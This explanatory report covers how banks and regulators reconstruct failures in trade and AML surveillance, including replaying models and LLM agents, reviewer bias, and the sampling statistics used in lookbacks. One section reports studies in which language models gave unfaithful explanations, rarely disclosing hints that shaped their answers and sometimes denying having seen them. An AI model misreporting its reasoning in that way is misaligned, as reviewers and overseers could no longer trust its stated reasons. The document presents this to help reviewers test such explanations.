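JPMorgan's case shows how US regulators divide a review between a bank and an outsider. The Federal Reserve and the OCC each issued an order in March 2024 over trading that the bank had failed to monitor, and the CFTC issued one in May. The Federal Reserve (2024) fined the bank about $98.2 million. Penalties from the three regulators totaled about $448 million after subtracting the amounts the CFTC agreed to offset.

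The OCC's *Consent Order* required JPMorgan to hire an independent third party, and let the OCC object to the choice, the scope and the work plan. The third party had to assess the whole surveillance programme, including the list of trading venues, the data checks, the alert scenarios and the handling of alerts. The Federal Reserve wanted a similar assessment by someone acceptable to its regional Reserve Bank, with a written report covering seven items. JPMorgan had 90 days to make the appointment.

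The CFTC's *Order Instituting Proceedings* (2024) gave the firm 90 days to hire a consultant, who then had 120 days to report on six items, including how the firm would deal with the unmonitored trading it had found.

But the OCC and the CFTC left the search through that trading to JPMorgan itself. This was practical, since the bank knew its own data and the search involved billions of order messages. However, the bank also had a reason not to look too hard, because the OCC had reserved the right, in the *Consent Order* that set its $250 million penalty, to impose another one based on the results of the lookback.

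As safeguards, the OCC could extend the lookback, and JPMorgan's internal auditors had to validate the work. However, the same order required the bank to improve its internal audit of trade surveillance, so the auditors were validating the work while their own function needed improvement. An outsider could have re-examined a random sample of the trades that the bank had cleared. The OCC's 2013 guidance lists validating a bank's own lookback among the services a consultant might provide.

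The OCC also barred JPMorgan from joining new trading venues without the regulator's consent. This gave someone outside the bank the power to stop part of its business, and managers who wanted to expand could not overrule that decision.

The OCC ended its order on 30 March 2026 without explaining why, according to Bloomberg Law's *JPMorgan Released From OCC Order Over Trading Surveillance Gaps* (2026). Banking Dive reported no sign at that time that the companion Federal Reserve order had ended, but it seems to have missed an earlier announcement. *Fed Terminates 3 Actions Against Credit Suisse, JPMorgan* (Price, 2025) reported in December 2025 that the Federal Reserve had lifted orders against the two banks, including one over trade surveillance. The end of an order suggests that the regulator is satisfied, but it doesn't show what the independent assessor found or whether the assessor made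 any difference.

### Independence against knowledge of the system

The FCA considers both a skilled person's specialist knowledge of the firm and their detachment from it, and it may accept the firm's existing auditor to save money. But it warns that someone who helped develop a system may be the wrong person to assess it. The OCC is stricter about earlier involvement and disqualifies a consultant who has already reviewed the same transactions or assessed the policies at issue.

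A strict independence rule can exclude the few people who understand the system. The invented bank's model owner may know that his model treats a blank country as domestic, while an outsider could take weeks to discover it. His interest in the result doesn't matter much here, because the team can check his claim. The validator deletes the country from alerts with a known foreign counterparty and compares the scores, which should fall if the model owner is right.

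A test of this kind cannot settle how far back the team should look, or whether a closed alert about a car dealer deserved further inquiry. On these questions, someone with a stake in the answer can make the incident look smaller without lying. The model owner might plausibly suggest starting on 1 March, when the payment system changed, but that would leave every earlier closure unexamined, including any that the model got wrong for another reason. People who worked on the system should therefore help explain it, and independent people should decide the scope and judge the cases.

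None of the JPMorgan orders describes the bank's surveillance as machine learning. The orders' independence rules concern people rather than software, so they apply to AI with little change. Insiders are probably needed more with AI, though this is an inference. A newcomer usually can't tell from a learned model's weights why an alert scored 0.15, so an independent validator needs to be able to run the model, not just read about it.

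### Blame and accountability

Hospitals have long held morbidity and mortality conferences, where doctors discuss deaths and complications to learn from them. Mui, Sittig and colleagues (2026), in *AI Morbidity and Mortality*, propose the same kind of meeting for errors and near misses involving clinical AI. They want it to be "blame-free but not accountability-free", meaning that reviewers avoid blaming individuals but every corrective action has an owner and a deadline. The body in charge must be independent of the AI's developers and suppliers. Software may help sort cases, but people make the final classification.

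The proposal divides each failure into a trigger, a mechanism, a clinical pathway and a corrective action. At the invented bank, the trigger was the blank country field, and the mechanism was the model's treatment of it as domestic. The pathway was the closure of an alert that no analyst had seen. One corrective action might be to send every alert with a blank country to an analyst. The scheme is useful here because it prevents the team from blaming only bad data and overlooking how the model handled it.

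There is no evidence yet that such reviews reduce errors. Mui and colleagues tried their scheme on five illustrative cases, which two of them classified separately under the four headings. The two agreed on all 20 classifications, but both had helped write the scheme, so their agreement doesn't show that other people would apply it the same way. Mui and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme still needs prospective testing.

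Finance also has rules that hospitals do not. Under the UK's senior managers regime, named people are responsible for particular parts of a firm. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the FCA can take action against that manager for failing to take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position. In the US, the CFTC required JPMorgan's chief compliance officer and another senior executive to sign a certificate when the repairs were complete, and the OCC told the bank's board to hold managers and staff accountable for carrying out its order.

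The argument for a blame-free inquiry is that people hide problems when they fear punishment. If the invented bank dismisses the engineer who released the new payment system, the next engineer to notice a blank field may not report it. But some failures involve more than honest mistakes. Staff at Bank of America had known for some time that a threshold was too high, and reviewers who examined only how the software worked would have missed this, the most important fact.

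The two aims conflict less than they seem to, because the UK test requires a manager to take reasonable steps and doesn't make her guilty of every error by her staff. The engineer's slip and the manager's failure to assign anyone to watch the closure rate are separate matters. The review team can establish both, describe people by their roles and leave discipline to others. It should decide in advance which findings it will refer to them, such as altered records or a deliberately suppressed warning.

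The team can't honestly offer witnesses immunity, because regulators may obtain its notes and UK conduct rules require staff to be open with regulators. Witnesses should know this before they speak, and also that the firm's lawyer represents the firm, not them. Some will say less as a result, but a false promise of secrecy would do more damage to the next review.

### Evidence from suppliers

Reviewers may need evidence from outside the firm. Some of the feeds that JPMorgan had not set up properly were meant for a third-party surveillance system. In such a case, reviewers need both the bank's records of what it sent and the supplier's logs of what arrived.

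For market abuse, the 2016 EU regulation requires a firm that outsources its analysis to retain direct access to all relevant information about the analysis and the alerts. Once the FCA has called in a skilled person, section 166 goes further and requires anyone who has provided services to the firm on the matter to give the skilled person reasonable assistance. An ordinary internal review has no such power over a supplier, so the firm has to rely on its contract.

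The contract should entitle the firm to the exact model version, its settings, the history of changes, the data received and the score given to each alert. It should set a deadline in days and require the supplier to make its engineers available for questions. A supplier may refuse to hand over the model itself, to protect its design. The team can then ask to run chosen records through the old version on the supplier's machines while the validator watches.

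If the logs no longer exist, the review should continue without them. Mui and colleagues recommend recording the gap as a limit on the findings and, where it matters, treating it as a weakness that needs its own corrective action. This advice also suits banks, because otherwise a supplier could prevent any finding about its product by keeping no records.

### Privilege and confidential reports

Legal privilege lets a firm keep certain communications with its lawyers from opponents and, in many cases, from the authorities. The Law360 article notes that firms often have outside counsel direct a lookback so that they can discuss difficult questions under privilege. It advises a separate, unprivileged stream of work for material that regulators will need.

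Legal advice about the firm's liability should stay in the privileged part of the review, while the timeline, test results and causes belong in the non-privileged part. Sending payment records and model logs to a lawyer does not make them privileged. If a bank marked everything as privileged, its engineers might never see the explanation of the fault they have to repair. Some healthcare reviews have a simpler solution because US law can directly protect the work of a qualifying patient-safety system.

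Access to suspicious activity reports (SARs) needs tighter limits. US law forbids a bank, and anyone working for it, to disclose a SAR or any information that would reveal its existence, except to certain authorities and in a few other circumstances. The rule doesn't cover information about the underlying payments. UK law makes it a crime for staff of a regulated firm to reveal that someone has filed a report if doing so is likely to prejudice an investigation. Firms must also keep a suspicious transaction and order report (STOR) from the person it concerns and anyone who doesn't need to know about it.

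These limits still allow outside reviewers. The OCC has ordered consultants to decide whether banks should file new SARs or correct old ones, which requires reading the reports. The investigator and the lawyer will usually need access to them. The data engineer can normally work with payments and alert numbers, and the supplier has even less reason to see a report.

Removing suspicious activity reports (SARs) from a shared file may not be enough, because a column marked "SAR filed: yes or no" still reveals whether a report exists, which the law protects. For most tests of the invented bank's model, the team could replace that column with "needed an analyst: yes or no", which the investigator fills in after reading each case. If a supervised model was trained on past SARs, its training data would also identify customers the bank had reported, and the bank would have to restrict that data as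 carefully as the reports themselves.

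## Reconstructing the failure and finding its causes

The model owner at the invented bank has told the review team that his model treats a blank country field as domestic. This fits what the team knows, but the team still needs evidence that the blank field changed the scores. It also needs to know how many alerts the fault affected and whether anything else went wrong at the same time.

### What to save first

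The hypothetical bank's engineers will want to fill in the missing countries, but once they overwrite the blanks, nobody can check what data the model received. The team should suspend any routine deletion of logs and copy the original records before anyone corrects them.

The model calculates its score from features, which are values that other software derives from payments, such as the share of a customer's money that goes abroad. The team needs those values too, because the fault may lie in the step that produced them.

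| Evidence | What to save | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Input data | Records exactly as the system received them, including blanks | Finding errors that a later correction would hide |
| Model and code | The version in use on each date, with the code that prepares its data | Running the same system again |
| Features | The values calculated for each alert | Finding where a blank became "domestic" |
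| Thresholds | Every setting and the dates on which it changed | Separating a calibration fault from a model fault |
| Score | The original score of each alert | Checking that a replay matches the original |
| Explanation | The text or chart that the analyst saw | Judging her decision on what she had in front of her |
| Analyst's actions | Pages opened, notes, decision and times | Telling an investigation from a quick click |
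| Change records | Software releases, new data feeds and approvals | Dating the fault and finding who approved the change |

The team can also calculate a hash of each file, a short code that changes if the contents change. Khatchadourian (2026) points out in *Replayable Financial Agents* that a hash can be used to detect a change but not to explain it, so the team also has to keep the contents.

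### Replaying the closed alerts

In a replay, the team runs past data through a recorded or corrected version of the system and compares the results. The team changes one thing at a time so it can tell which change caused a difference.

The team first reruns the 20,000 alerts from March and April through the saved model without changing anything, using the records as the model originally received them. The model should close the same 12,000 alerts and pass on the same 8,000. If it doesn't, the team has the wrong version or is missing some data, and it can't trust any later result.

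For the second run, the team restores the counterparty country from the original payment messages and changes nothing else. In the invented case, 6,000 of the 12,000 closed alerts now score above 0.20, so the model would have sent them to an analyst. The other 6,000 stay below 0.20.

The team now has a list of the extra closures, which the monthly totals couldn't provide, but it doesn't yet know how many were suspicious.

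The team should also test anything else that changed on 1 March. It puts the blanks back, corrects another field that the new payment system fills differently, and runs the model again. Then it corrects both fields together, because either fault can hide the effect of correcting the other. Suppose a closed alert scored 0.10, and restoring the country raises the score to 0.17 while correcting the other field raises it to 0.16. Neither correction alone would have kept the alert open, but both together might raise the score to 0.25.

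The team can also extend the validator's deletion test to the January and February alerts, which had complete data. If the blank field explains the failure, removing the country from the kinds of payment that lost it in March should raise closures from 6,000 to roughly 12,000.

All these runs have to use what the bank knew on the date of each alert. After the police request, the bank may have raised the customer's risk rating. If the replay used the new rating, the old alert would score higher for a reason that didn't exist when the model closed it.

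Replay also can't show whether the payment system or the model was the single cause, because correcting either would have prevented the 6,000 closures. The bank needs to repair both, since another field could go blank later.

### Replaying an agent

A language model that investigates alerts is harder to replay because it can select what it reads. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) lists some of the material that such a model may read, including customer profiles, transaction descriptions, the narrative attached to the alert, news snippets and internal policy text. A change in any of these can change the decision.

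The team therefore has to save the prompt, the retrieved documents as the agent read them, and every tool call with its inputs and results. It also needs the model version, the settings, and the agent's stopping rules. Khatchadourian recommends recording the settings that the software actually sent. In his own experiments, the logs for one supplier's models recorded a temperature of zero, which normally reduces random variation, but the requests had omitted the setting.

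Khatchadourian distinguishes two kinds of replay. In a live rerun, the agent calls its tools again and may get different results because a customer's profile or a sanctions list has changed, so the rerun shows what the agent would do today. In a controlled replay, the team supplies the saved results, which brings the replay closer to what happened at the time. But the agent may make a tool call that it didn't make before, for which there is no saved result, so the team needs to decide in advance how to handle it.

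An agent may behave differently from one run to the next even when everything is held fixed. Khatchadourian gave 50 invented compliance alerts to Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, three times each, and the model reached the same decision all three times on 41 of them. In *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026), the newer models GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 each handled 100 synthetic cases, half compliance alerts and half data errors, three times. On average, 94 to 95 percent of the usable runs ended in the most common decision for their case, but only 45 to 52 percent followed the most common path, defined as the sequence of tool calls with their inputs and results.

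Some of these differences are trivial, such as a change of wording in a note, but others affect the evidence. In one case about a data error, Claude Sonnet 5 used the same four tools in the same order and reached the same decision in every run. But in one run it searched for earlier fixes under a slightly different term and found nothing, while the searches in the other two runs returned a record of 50 similar cases.

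A single replay therefore proves little. Suppose an agent dismisses an alert nine times in ten. The team restores a missing document, runs the agent once, and the agent escalates the alert. The document may have caused this, but the agent would have escalated it one time in ten anyway. A few matching runs are also weak evidence that an agent is stable. The chance that k independent runs all agree is

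0.9^k + 0.1^k

which is 73 percent for three runs and 43 percent for eight. The team should run both versions many times and compare how often each one dismisses the alert.

The reconstruction should compare facts as well as decisions. Khatchadourian and Franco's *LLM Output Drift* (2025) counts two outputs as different if they cite different sources or contain different numbers, even if the rest of the wording matches. By this measure, a summary that gives $1.05 million instead of $1.00 million has changed.

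Logs may be incomplete even when they match across runs. In *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian deleted the first tool call from each of 48 run records, and the records still agreed perfectly. A check for required tools caught 24 of the deletions, while comparing the records with a second log, written as each tool finished, caught all 48. A firm that keeps both logs can tell whether an agent skipped a sanctions check or ran one that went unrecorded.

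### Why an agent's reasons don't prove the cause

An agent can usually give reasons for its decision, but those reasons may not be what caused it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) calls an explanation faithful only if it identifies every factor that mattered to the decision and correctly describes how those factors led to it. If a reviewer can replace a step in the reasoning with its opposite and still get the same answer, that step didn't matter.

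Language models' explanations often omit what influenced their answers. Researchers have tested this by putting hints in questions and checking whether models that used the hints disclosed it. Models trained to reason at length did disclose it, but less than 20 percent of the time, according to a study that *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reviews. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes models that denied having seen a hint that changed their answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found misleading reasoning on ordinary questions without planted hints, although less of it in models that reason at length.

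These tests used questions rather than alerts, so the 20 percent figure may not apply to a bank's agent. But they are reason enough to test a rationale before accepting it. Suppose an agent dismissed an alert and wrote that large cash deposits are normal for a car dealer. The team can rerun the case many times with and without the customer's occupation in the file. If the agent dismisses the alert in 18 of 20 runs with the occupation and 17 of 20 without it, the stated reason made little difference. The rationale is still worth keeping, because the team can use it to decide what to test and it shows what the analyst read.

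### Causes behind the technical fault

Replaying an alert can show why the software closed it, but not why the firm let the failure continue for two months. The team has to trace the failure from the data to the people who were responsible for the system.

| Level | Cause at the invented bank | How the team can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The new payment system left the country blank | Compare output from before and after 1 March |
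| Model | It treated a blank as domestic | Restore only the country and replay |
| Calibration | The threshold stayed at 0.20 while many scores fell | Replay with lower thresholds |
| Workflow | Closed alerts went to nobody | Trace several alerts through the logs |
| Human judgement | Staff saw a shorter queue and did not ask why | Interview analysts and their managers |
| Governance | Nobody had to retest the model after a change elsewhere | Read the change records and job descriptions |

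For each suspected cause, the team should ask whether the failure would have happened without it. A lower threshold would have sent analysts some of the wrongly closed alerts, but also many that the model was right to close. Calibration is therefore a weaker explanation than the blank field.

The team also needs to check who else relied on the faulty part. Bank of America's 20-point threshold also determined which alerts its brokerage arm, Merrill Lynch, investigated, according to the SEC, the US securities regulator. InvestmentNews' *Merrill Lynch, BofA's brokerage arm, hit with $7.5M SEC fine* (2026) reports that Merrill failed to file hundreds of suspicious activity reports over more than four years and agreed to pay $7.5 million.

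A web search found no published case from 2025 or 2026 in which a regulator or firm traced a surveillance failure to machine learning or a language model. The search was narrow, and firms have little reason to publicise such failures, so this doesn't show that none occurred.

The closest case is still Community Federal Savings Bank, whose triage system wrongly closed alerts. Secondary accounts of the case can mislead. Financial Services Perspectives (2026) says the "very high percentage" of alerts that the system closed should have gone to further review, but the OCC didn't find that every closure was wrong. American Banker's *Sponsor bank for Wise, Crypto.com told to fix AML program* notes that a 2020 order had already required the bank to plan how to control its money-laundering risk, which points to a problem of governance as well as software.

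### Dinosaur Merchant Bank

The fullest public account of how such causes combine concerns Dinosaur Merchant Bank, a London broker. The firm offered contracts for difference (CFDs), which let a client profit from a change in a share's price without owning the share. Clients usually put down only part of the value, so a small price move can bring a large profit, which makes CFDs attractive to insider dealers. The FCA fined the firm £338,000 in March 2026. The FCA doesn't describe the firm's surveillance system as machine learning.

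According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2026), the board learned in December 2023 that the system was failing to pick up the news items it used to help trigger insider dealing alerts. The firm repeatedly asked the supplier to repair the fault, which appeared in the monthly compliance reports for six months, but nobody introduced another check in the meantime. The firm began to replace the system in June 2024, but the new one didn't start working until April 2025, about 16 months after the board learned of the fault.

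Meanwhile, on 1 June 2024, the firm launched a new order system that let clients trade directly on exchanges instead of phoning, emailing or messaging a broker. The surveillance system should have received these orders too, but nobody was responsible for making sure it did, and nobody checked after the launch.

In August the FCA noticed that the firm's transaction reports, the records it routinely sends the regulator, mixed up buyers and sellers and gave the time of trades as 00:00:00. After what it called a "thorough internal review", the firm traced both errors to the new order system and found that they affected every transaction since the launch. It had fixed the errors by 16 August.

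The review had found the right system and the right start date, but it reported no other anomalies. It missed the fact that the same system was sending nothing to surveillance. If the reviewers had listed every system that was supposed to receive the orders and checked each one, they would probably have found the gap. Instead, the firm found it on 24 September, after the FCA had asked about two sets of suspicious trades. (The FCA's press release dates the discovery to October, when the firm connected the two systems.)

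The invented bank could make the same mistake. Its team should list every system that uses the counterparty country, including sanctions screening, before concluding that the fault affected only the closure model.

### Similar trades, different causes

The FCA described three sets of trades that Dinosaur should have reported but didn't. In each, clients bought CFDs shortly before news moved the price and then sold at a profit.

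| Trades | Profit | Main reason the firm missed them |
|---|---|---|
| Client A in Stock A, June 2024 | £433,685 | Staff misread the date of the news |
| Clients A and B in Stock B, July 2024 | £290,536 and £1,285,178 | The trades did not reach the surveillance system |
| Client C in Stock C, January and February 2025 | £3,359,841 | The insider dealing scenario looked back only seven days |

The system did raise some alerts for Stock A because it received data on the trades from another source, but none were for insider dealing. The client had bought before the news came out, which made the trading suspicious, but staff thought he had bought afterwards and closed the alerts.

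By then the firm had repaired the data feed, so Client C's trades reached the system. It raised alerts about the size of the orders but none for insider dealing. Its seven-day window covered only five working days, and the FCA concluded that a longer window would have produced an alert.

Stock B may have involved several faults at once. The firm told the FCA that the system had raised no alert despite its seven-day window, but the system had never received the trades, so it could not have flagged them. The clients had also bought about a week before the news, near the edge of the window, and the news feed was still faulty. Any of these problems alone might have prevented an alert. This is an inference from the FCA's account, which gives the date of purchase only as mid-July.

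Other weaknesses let the failures continue. Brokers took their concerns to the head of their desk instead of straight to compliance, and nobody recorded concerns that stopped there. When a concern did reach compliance, nobody checked whether the system had raised an alert for the same trade. The FCA thinks such a check would probably have revealed the gap sooner. The monthly quality check covered only alerts that staff had already investigated further or that the software rated high-risk, and compliance had no document explaining what that rating meant.

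The board saw the number of alerts each month, but without the earlier months for comparison. Alerts fell by 42 percent after the new order system arrived, while trades rose by 45 percent. The number of alerts per trade was therefore

0.58 / 1.45 = 0.40

of what it had been, a fall of about 60 percent. The figure is approximate because the notice gives differing comparison periods. In one place the 45 percent rise is measured against the previous six months, and in another against the previous four, which is also the period used for the alerts. The result doesn't depend much on this. If trades had risen by only 30 percent, alerts per trade would still have fallen by 55 percent.

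The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright concludes that firms should test their surveillance before a new trading platform goes live. This advice applies equally to AI, since a learned model can't assess trades it never receives. The lesson about the window probably applies too, because a learned model may also calculate its features over a fixed period, but this is an inference.

### What the re-run measured

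In July 2025 Dinosaur ran the 2,194 trades from the gap through its new surveillance system, which produced 2,916 alerts, 2,723 for insider dealing and 193 for market manipulation. After reviewing the alerts, the firm sent the FCA multiple late STORs.

The 2,916 alerts reflect both the addition of the missing trades and the change of system, so they don't show what the old system would have flagged if it had received those trades. The old system had a faulty news feed and a short window. The new one came from a different supplier and probably also used different scenarios and thresholds.

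To separate the effects of the missing news data and the short window, the firm would have needed to run the trades through the old system unchanged, then with a working news feed, and then with a longer window. Comparing the first two runs would have isolated the effect of the missing data. This may no longer have been possible once the firm had left its old supplier, so reviewers should save a working copy of a system before they lose access to it.

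The new system was the more sensible choice for finding suspicious trades, because the old one would probably have missed some of them again. A firm that needs both answers has to do both runs.

### Analysts who follow the software

The misread date at Dinosaur was a human error that went against the software's alerts. People can also make the opposite mistake and trust software too much. This tendency, called automation bias, leads them to rely on a system's output and discount information that contradicts it.

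The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions presented as coming from AI when a correction took extra effort, and when they had a favourable view of AI. At a bank, closing an alert may take one click while escalating it takes a page of writing. If so, reviewers should consider whether this difference in effort encouraged analysts to accept a recommendation to close.

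Experts doing their own work seem less prone to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reviewed earlier experiments and counted nine that found the bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task. All four that found no bias tested experts on realistic work, and three others that did the same found much weaker effects.

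*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) also compared people at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public on identification tasks. When the AI gave wrong advice on easy tasks, the West Point group's odds of following it were about 61 percent lower, after adjusting for age, trust in AI and other factors. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 19 to 81 percent.

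Alert analysts are professionals too, but they often work through long queues. It isn't clear how much this matters, because studies disagree on whether people rely on automation more or less when they are short of time (*Stuck on Suggestions*, 2026).

Showing analysts an explanation of a model's score may not improve their decisions. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022) describes an experiment in which real fraud analysts could approve a transaction, reject it or pass it to a senior colleague. They saw the model's score, and sometimes an explanation of it. *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023) reports that none of the three explanation methods improved their decisions compared with the score alone. Reviewers therefore shouldn't assume that an analyst who saw an explanation understood the model's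 mistake.

Researchers can measure automation bias by counting how often people change an initially correct judgement after seeing a wrong recommendation. Banks can seldom do this from their logs, because analysts usually see the recommendation before they have recorded a view. A review team can give the same old cases to two groups of analysts and show the recommendation to only one group. If the group that saw it repeats the original mistake more often, the recommendation probably contributed to the mistake. At the invented bank, automation bias can't explain the individual closures, because no analyst saw those alerts.

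### Reviewers who know the outcome

Knowing the outcome biases reviewers in two ways. Hindsight bias makes an event seem more predictable after it has happened. Outcome bias makes people judge a decision by its result instead of by what the decision-maker knew.

The average effect of hindsight bias is modest. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average difference of 0.39 standard deviations. These results are similar, since a correlation of 0.17 corresponds to a difference of about 0.35 standard deviations if the groups are of equal size.

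Hindsight bias also doesn't always appear. In *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, people rated events as less foreseeable after learning the result than before. But when they tried to recall their earlier expectations, they remembered them as closer to what happened than they had been. A note written at the time is therefore better evidence for a review than an interview months later.

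Outcome bias may matter more when reviewers assign blame. Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025), in *Investigators are human too*, gave 212 people three hospital incidents, each with the findings of an investigation. The events stayed the same, but the outcome for the patient varied between little or no harm, severe harm and death. On a scale of 1 to 5, participants rated the staff's responsibility at 2.99 on average when there was little or no harm and 3.25 when the patient died. Of the 41 safety experts, six recommended punishment when there was little or no harm and ten when the patient died. The expert group was small, and the researchers recruited participants through social media, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere.

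A Dutch experiment found a similar effect among supervisors of trainee doctors. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, 62 supervisors assessed decisions in six cases with ambiguous diagnoses. They rated the decisions 6.26 out of 10 on average when the case ended well and 5.25 when it ended badly, although the descriptions differed only in the final sentence.

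This research includes no comparable experiment with financial investigators, but they make the same kind of judgement. At the invented bank, the alert about the customer in the police request will look more suspicious now than it did when the model closed it. The investigator should see it mixed in with other closed alerts and judge it from the file as it stood that day, without the police request. Someone else on the team has to prepare the files, because the investigator can't forget what she has already read. Lea and colleagues list this kind of blinding among the methods that still need testing in real investigations.

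## Counting what was missed or wrongly flagged

The invented bank replayed its alerts from March and April and found 6,000 closed ones that its model would have passed to analysts if it had received the counterparty's country. Most of these were probably harmless, as most alerts are, but people have to read them to find the ones that weren't.

### The period and the records

A lookback should start on the earliest date when the fault could have had an effect. It should end when someone has confirmed that the repair works, which may be weeks after the repair. At the invented bank, the period runs from 1 March to 30 April, the day the bank switched off automatic closure. The team should also read a separate sample of closures from January and February to check for earlier mistakes.

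A lookback that covers a short period can miss a lot, as U.S. Bank's did. According to FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), the bank capped the number of alerts its monitoring software raised from at least 2009 until 2014, which let it employ fewer investigators. Its lookbacks, which each covered only six months, produced more than 24,000 alerts and led the bank to file 2,121 late suspicious activity reports (SARs) on transactions worth over $700 million. FinCEN concluded that reviewing the remaining time would have revealed many more.

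The bank can't work out how many more cases there were by multiplying the six-month count, because it didn't choose those months at random, and its customers and settings may have differed in other years. A random sample from the whole period would have found fewer individual cases but shown whether the earlier years were better or worse.

The team also needs a complete list of the records that the fault could have affected. For closed alerts, the alert file is enough. If payments never reached the monitoring system, the list has to come from the payment system, because the monitoring system has no record of them.

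Some faults affect payments that did reach the monitoring system. Bushnell (2024) recalls in *Metro Bank’s £16m AML penalty* that one of NatWest's systems labelled cash deposits as cheques, so the bank monitored them under less demanding rules. A lookback limited to missing payments would have overlooked these deposits.

### Duplicates

One customer can trigger several alerts, and two alerts can concern the same payment, so the team has to decide what to count. Counting alerts is right for measuring the model's errors, but counting customers is better for measuring harm. The invented bank's figures are all counts of alerts.

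Two alerts are duplicates if they concern the same transactions and the same suspected behaviour. The team can merge them, keeping both reference numbers so that the totals still match the original file. A later alert about new payments isn't a duplicate, even if the customer and the scenario are the same.

U.S. Bank ignored this difference. After an alert on an account, a rule blocked new alerts on that account for 90 days, no matter how suspicious the new activity was and even if the earlier alert had led to a SAR. A limited 2013 review of three scenarios found that the rule had suppressed about 6,888 alerts that the bank's reviewers considered productive. Keeping only one alert per customer in a lookback would repeat this mistake.

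### Re-scoring

Running old records through a corrected system helps the team decide what to read first, but it doesn't show which customers were laundering money. Even when the invented bank's model has the right country, it can give a harmless alert a high score or a suspicious one a low score, so the team has to read some high-scoring and some low-scoring alerts.

A firm can limit a rerun to its faulty scenarios, as Coinbase Europe did with its five. But a firm that re-scores with a different system, as Dinosaur Merchant Bank did, can't tell how much of the result comes from the repair.

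### What a sample of 600 shows

The invented bank draws 600 of its 12,000 closed alerts at random. An investigator reads each one and decides whether it needed escalation, meaning that the facts available when the model closed it warranted further investigation. Nine of the 600, or 1.5 percent, needed escalation. If the same share applies to all 12,000, about 180 did.

Another random sample would probably have contained a few more or fewer such cases. A 95 percent confidence interval is a range that allows for this variation. It is calculated by a method whose ranges contain the true figure in at least 95 of every 100 samples, on average.

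If the true share is p, the chance of finding exactly k such alerts in a sample of n is

P(X = k) = [n! / (k!(n − k)!)] × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

The lower limit is the value of p at which a sample of 600 would contain nine or more of these alerts only 2.5 percent of the time. The upper limit is the value at which it would contain nine or fewer only 2.5 percent of the time:

P(X ≥ 9) = 0.025 gives p ≈ 0.7%

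P(X ≤ 9) = 0.025 gives p ≈ 2.8%

This is called the Clopper–Pearson interval, and spreadsheets and statistical software can calculate it. For the invented bank, it means that roughly 80 to 340 of the 12,000 closed alerts needed escalation.

A simpler textbook formula, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), gives 0.5 to 2.5 percent. It treats errors in both directions as equally likely, a poor approximation when the sample contains so few cases. Here it would lower the top of the range by about 40 alerts.

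The calculation assumes that the list of closures is complete and that each alert had the same chance of selection. Taking the 600 alerts that are easiest to retrieve would violate the second assumption. The formula also treats the list as infinitely long, but the bank reads one alert in twenty, so the true range is slightly narrower.

The alerts don't have to be independent of each other, as they did for the alarm on the daily closure rate, because here the bank's random draw decides which ones enter the sample. This changes if the bank draws customers at random and reads all their alerts. With m alerts per customer and a correlation ρ between the results for the same customer, the sample is worth less by a factor of

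1 + (m − 1)ρ

If each customer had three alerts and the correlation was 0.5, the factor would be 2, so 600 alerts would give only as much information as 300 drawn independently.

### Where the nine alerts were

The investigator shouldn't know the new scores while she reads, or she may look harder at the high-scoring alerts. Once she has finished, the team compares her decisions with the scores. In the sample, 300 alerts now score above 0.20 and 300 score below it. All nine that needed escalation are in the higher group. If each had been equally likely to fall in either group, the chance of this would be 0.5^9, or about one in 500.

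Finding none in the lower group doesn't prove that there are none among its 6,000 alerts. The team can calculate the highest rate at which a sample of 300 would still contain none at least 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

The lower group could therefore contain up to about 60 alerts that needed escalation. Dividing 3 by the sample size is a shortcut that also gives 1 percent.

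The invented bank then reads the rest of the higher group. Of its 6,000 alerts, 170 needed escalation, including the nine from the sample.

| Invented case | Now above 0.20 | Still below 0.20 | All closures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed alerts | 6,000 | 6,000 | 12,000 |
| Alerts in the sample | 300 | 300 | 600 |
| Sampled alerts that needed escalation | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Estimate from the sample | About 80–340 | Up to about 60 | About 80–340 |
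| After reading the whole higher group | 170 | Up to about 60 | About 170–230 |

Some customers may account for several of these 170 alerts, and further investigation will find an innocent explanation for others, so 170 is not a count of criminals.

### A blind second review

The confidence interval accounts for chance in which alerts were sampled, but not for the investigator's mistakes. If she missed a quarter of the alerts that needed escalation, the sample contained 12 such alerts, and the estimate should be 240 instead of 180.

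A second reviewer can help find such mistakes. He should get the same file as the first reviewer, but without her decision, her notes or the model's scores, because he may simply agree if he sees that she has already closed an alert. When the two disagree, a third person should decide without knowing who chose what.

The second reviewer has to read closed alerts as well as escalated ones. If he checked only the nine that the first reviewer escalated, he could only lower the count, because he would not see any alerts that were wrongly closed. Both reviewers can read all 600 sampled alerts. For the full group of 6,000, the second reviewer could read every escalated alert and a random tenth of the closed ones.

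Before starting, the invented bank tests its two reviewers on 200 old alerts, including many suspicious ones.

| Invented test | Second reviewer escalates | Second reviewer closes |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer escalates | 20 | 10 |
| First reviewer closes | 10 | 160 |

They agree on 180 of the 200, or 90 percent. This sounds better than it is, because both close most alerts and would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

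κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if each reviewer kept the same rate of escalation but assigned decisions at random. Each escalates 15 percent of the alerts and closes 85 percent, so

p_e = 0.15 × 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.745

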